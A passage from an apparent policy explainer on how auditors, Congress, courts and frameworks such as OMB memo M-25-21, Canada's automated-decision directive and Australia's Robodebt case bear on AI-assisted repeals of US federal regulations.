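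The Unified Agenda, OIRA's published list of planned rules, gives earlier warning. The law calls for one every six months, but the administration appears to have chosen to publish only one for 2026, according to Dobkin's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The 2026 agenda came out on 3 July and listed 702 planned cuts to regulations. Agencies had already completed 752 since the previous October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*.

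In memorandum M-25-36, Clark also repeated the President's April 2025 instruction to skip public comment when repealing facially unlawful rules. Lewis reports in *The Trump Administration’s Latest Strategy to Rush Deregulation* that agencies seemed reluctant to do this on a large scale, perhaps because the legal theory is weak. A month before the memorandum, Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas had rejected an agency's argument that it could skip comment because the statute compelled its rule.

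OIRA may not be a neutral judge of AI-assisted repeals. It is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which, according to Skerry, held a video call in August 2025 where officials discussed SweetREX.

### Does drafting a repeal count as high-impact AI?

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. An agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review or appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to put these safeguards in place. They are supposed to stop using systems that don't comply, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers and exempt small pilots.

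A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to government programmes, and health and safety. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, such as deciding who gets benefits. The list does not include writing or repealing rules, so those uses are high-impact only if they meet the general definition.

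Ending a humanities grant because ChatGPT answered "yes" fits that definition well, since the answer could determine whether someone kept federal money. Using AI to choose rules for repeal is a less clear case. If HUD staff had deleted every section marked NO unless someone objected, the label would have been the principal basis for most deletions, and some of those would have affected people's housing. HUD could reply that the tool only made suggestions. Drafting a preamble after officials have independently decided on the repeal probably falls outside the definition, even if Gemini writes every word.

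Agencies have a reason to describe their tools as advisory. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reports that the Department of Labor uses AI to find anomalies in grant documents and states in an internal description that "all decisions remain fully in human hands". That may be true, but the definition depends on how much the output influences the decision, and an agency can't establish that without knowing how often its staff overrule the tool.

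HUD left SweetREX out of its public AI inventory, so outsiders can't tell whether the department ever considered the question. They would probably also struggle to enforce the safeguards, because OMB wrote them as instructions to agencies.

### Auditors can report but not reverse

Most large federal departments have an inspector general, who investigates waste, fraud and misconduct and can demand the department's records. Those records could include the SweetREX files that HUD withheld from the public. HUD's inspector general could have lawyers re-analyse a random sample of sections and publish the share that the tool got wrong. A high error rate would embarrass HUD and help anyone challenging the repeals, but HUD would still decide what to do about them.

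The President dismissed many inspectors general in January 2025, including those at HUD and Transportation. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. In June 2026 Transportation still had an acting inspector general, and lawmakers wrote to that official about the transport secretary's appearance in a reality show (Senator Murray's office, 2026). Lawmakers could request an audit of the department's Gemini drafts in the same way. An acting inspector general may be less willing to agree, since the President can choose someone else for the permanent job.

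The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so it is further from the President's control. Agencies send it their final rules. For each major rule, GAO reports to Congress within 15 days on whether the agency completed the required procedural steps. These reports wouldn't reveal a misread statute, because an agency can complete every step and still get the law wrong. GAO could find such errors in a full audit, but that usually takes many months. Neither GAO nor an inspector general appears to have published an audit of an AI-assisted repeal.

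Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, argues that a company loses customers when bad AI makes its product worse, but government faces no equivalent loss. He concludes that there is no "non-political check" on poor use, Government Executive reports. Auditors are such a check, though he is right that they can't make an agency bear the consequences of its mistakes.

### What Congress can do

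Congress can order an agency to keep a rule, or forbid it to spend money on changing one, as it once did with fuel-economy standards. Either step can prevent a repeal, but the President would normally have to sign the law.

Congress can also use the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to cancel an agency's recent repeal of a rule. If both houses pass a resolution disapproving the repeal and the president signs it, the old rule comes back as if the repeal had never taken effect. The agency then can't issue substantially the same repeal unless a new statute authorizes it. In September 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency removed its methane limits for the oil and gas industry. Congress disapproved the repeal, and President Biden signed the resolution in June 2021, nine months later. Donald Trump, who was president when the agency made the repeal, would very probably have vetoed the resolution.

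Letters are much quicker, but agencies can ignore them. On 16 April 2025, 48 House Democrats wrote to OMB about DOGE's use of AI, according to FedScoop. In the letter, published by Representative Beyer's office (2025), they support AI in government if it has "proper transparency, vetting, and oversight". They asked whether anyone had used AI to make or recommend decisions about federal funding and requested an answer by 25 April, as Dille reported for the news site MeriTalk.

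The signatories asked this question two weeks after DOGE had sent termination notices for more than 1,400 humanities grants. An honest answer would have revealed the use of ChatGPT that month, but the details emerged only through the lawsuit. They were in the minority party, which normally can't issue subpoenas on its own.

Lawmakers sometimes find out about a repeal before it takes effect. In March 2026, a group of them objected to a plan to repeal parts of the Transportation Department's civil-rights rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had listed the repeal as a final rule without public comment. In a letter published by Representative Simon's office (2026), the lawmakers argued that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an opportunity to comment.

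Members of Congress can question officials about a tool even earlier, at hearings. In 2026 Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez asked OMB's director, Russell Vought, whether his office was building an AI tool to flag grants that didn't match the President's agenda. According to FedScoop, he confirmed that OMB was working on such technology but didn't think it had awarded a contract yet, and said agency officials would still make the decisions. With his answer on record before the tool exists, Congress could make the tool's funding conditional on an error rate or saved prompts.

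H.R. 67, the Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act, is the main pending bill on AI and existing regulations. It would encourage agencies to use AI when reviewing those regulations and let agency heads order a review of any regulation they chose. Skerry opposes the bill because she expects such reviews to weaken rules more often than they strengthen them. Lawmakers could keep the AI search tools and reduce that risk by requiring agencies to look for missing protections as well as excess burdens.

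### Federal advice and state laws

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that advises others on procedure, considered this use of AI before DOGE existed. In Recommendation 2023-3, it suggested using algorithmic tools to find outdated, redundant or overlapping rules, and rules with typing errors or wrong cross-references. According to Skerry, it also asked the General Services Administration to explore tools the whole government could share, and OMB to issue guidance on them.

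A person can check most of these results quickly. But the recommendation is only advice, so an agency can ignore it, and the Conference can't block a repeal.

State laws on automated decisions bind state agencies, not HUD or the Department of Transportation. New York's governor signed the best-known one, the LOADinG Act, in December 2024. It originally required regular impact assessments, and meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems for decisions affecting people's benefits, rights or safety. Amendments in early 2025 appear to have narrowed it mainly to employment tools and a state inventory of AI. Even the original version was aimed at decisions about people, so it probably wouldn't have covered a tool that recommends which rules to repeal.

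Ohio has a more useful check on repeals, under a law that isn't specific to AI. A joint committee of the legislature reviews the rules that state agencies propose to adopt, change or rescind, and can recommend that the legislature invalidate them. So someone who still needs a rule that Ohio's software flagged as obsolete can object to elected members before the rule is rescinded.

### How Canada scores automated decisions

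Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sets safeguards according to the likely harm. Before a federal department starts using a system, it fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers about risk add up to a raw score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Other questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. If it earns at least 80% of the points available for those questions, the raw score falls by 15%.

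The result places the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting, hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent, irreversible | A person |

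Departments must also tell people more about the system at higher levels. At Levels III and IV, the department must publish a plain-language description of how the system works and how it supports the decision.

Departments score their own systems, and good marks for reducing risk would move a system with a raw score of 56% from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Levels III and IV do require a person to make it, but the evidence on human oversight shows that this doesn't guarantee errors will be caught.

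The directive covers administrative decisions about a "client", such as a person applying for a visa or a benefit, but not rulemaking. A Canadian department that used ChatGPT to end grants would probably have to complete the assessment, because each recipient is a client, but a department that used it to choose regulations for repeal would not.

The idea could still apply to repeals, because the levels depend partly on how hard an effect is to reverse. A ferry agency could let one employee approve the removal of a report on newspaper racks. It could require approval from two lawyers and a search for dependencies before removing a safety rule or a definition that ten other rules use.

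### How Australia stopped Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a simple calculation that had no legal basis. It did not use a language model, but it shows that such an error can last a long time even when several bodies are in a position to notice it.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2015 the government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year, and compared the average with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported. Suppose a student earned nothing for six months while receiving benefits, then earned A$26,000 in the second half of the year. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden that much in every fortnight on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

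Before automation, staff had investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. At its peak, the scheme sent out roughly that many letters a week.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, criticized the scheme's fairness but did not find it illegal. The royal commission later found that departments had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. An auditor of an AI-assisted repeal could also miss a legal error by relying on the agency's account of what the statute requires.

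Also in 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court ruled on the question, and the scheme continued. Recipients could win their own cases without changing how the scheme treated everyone else.

The scheme began to fail when legal aid lawyers took cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that the debt of one applicant, Deanna Amato, was invalid. In 2020 it promised refunds. The following year, the court that approved a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it.

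The royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. In a sealed chapter, it also referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate the referrals it received, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

Besides the refunds, the government agreed to pay compensation in two settlements. The first was worth A$112 million. The commission then uncovered evidence of what officials had known, and lawyers for the victims reopened the case. In September 2025, more than ten years after the first legal warning, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

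### Checking before a repeal takes effect, or afterwards

If an agency met the Transportation Department's 30-day target for a draft, then had a 14-day review and no public comment, a repeal could be ready to take effect 44 days after the initial idea. A freedom-of-information request filed on the first day would take four of those six weeks even if the agency answered on time. An inspector general would barely have had time to choose a sample to review.

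Bringing a rule back is much slower because, unless a court or Congress cancels the repeal, the agency has to go through the full rulemaking procedure again. President Trump's first administration repealed the 2015 definition of protected waters in 2019. The Biden administration took office in January 2021 but didn't publish its own definition until January 2023, and it never restored the 2015 one. By then, a court had struck down the intervening version. The ferry agency faces a further obstacle, because the restored drill could count as a new regulation under the ten-for-one order. If the rule counted as significant, the agency would have to find ten others to remove.

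Checks before the decision delay sound repeals as well as wrongful ones. M-25-36 cut the usual review for repeals with a factual record from 90 days to 28, or by about two months. Suppose a wrongful repeal lasts 19 months before someone reverses it, as the education grants directive did, and does as much harm each month as a sound repeal does good. If the extra two months of review caught 70% of wrongful repeals, they would be worthwhile when more than about 13% of proposed repeals were wrongful. If they caught only 10%, more than half of proposed repeals would have to be wrongful to justify the delay.

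The argument for a longer OIRA review therefore depends on whether its staff would find the errors, which nobody has measured. Staff might find little in two more months of reading polished preambles, but could catch many errors in two weeks of re-analysing a random sample and running trial deletions.

An agency can also publish a repeal with a later effective date. This gives the captains' association time to find the broken licensing rule, and auditors time to draw a sample, while crews keep holding the drill. If someone sues, the APA lets the agency postpone the effective date until the court has ruled. The operators would pay for the drill a little longer, which the ferry agency estimates at about $330,000 a month.
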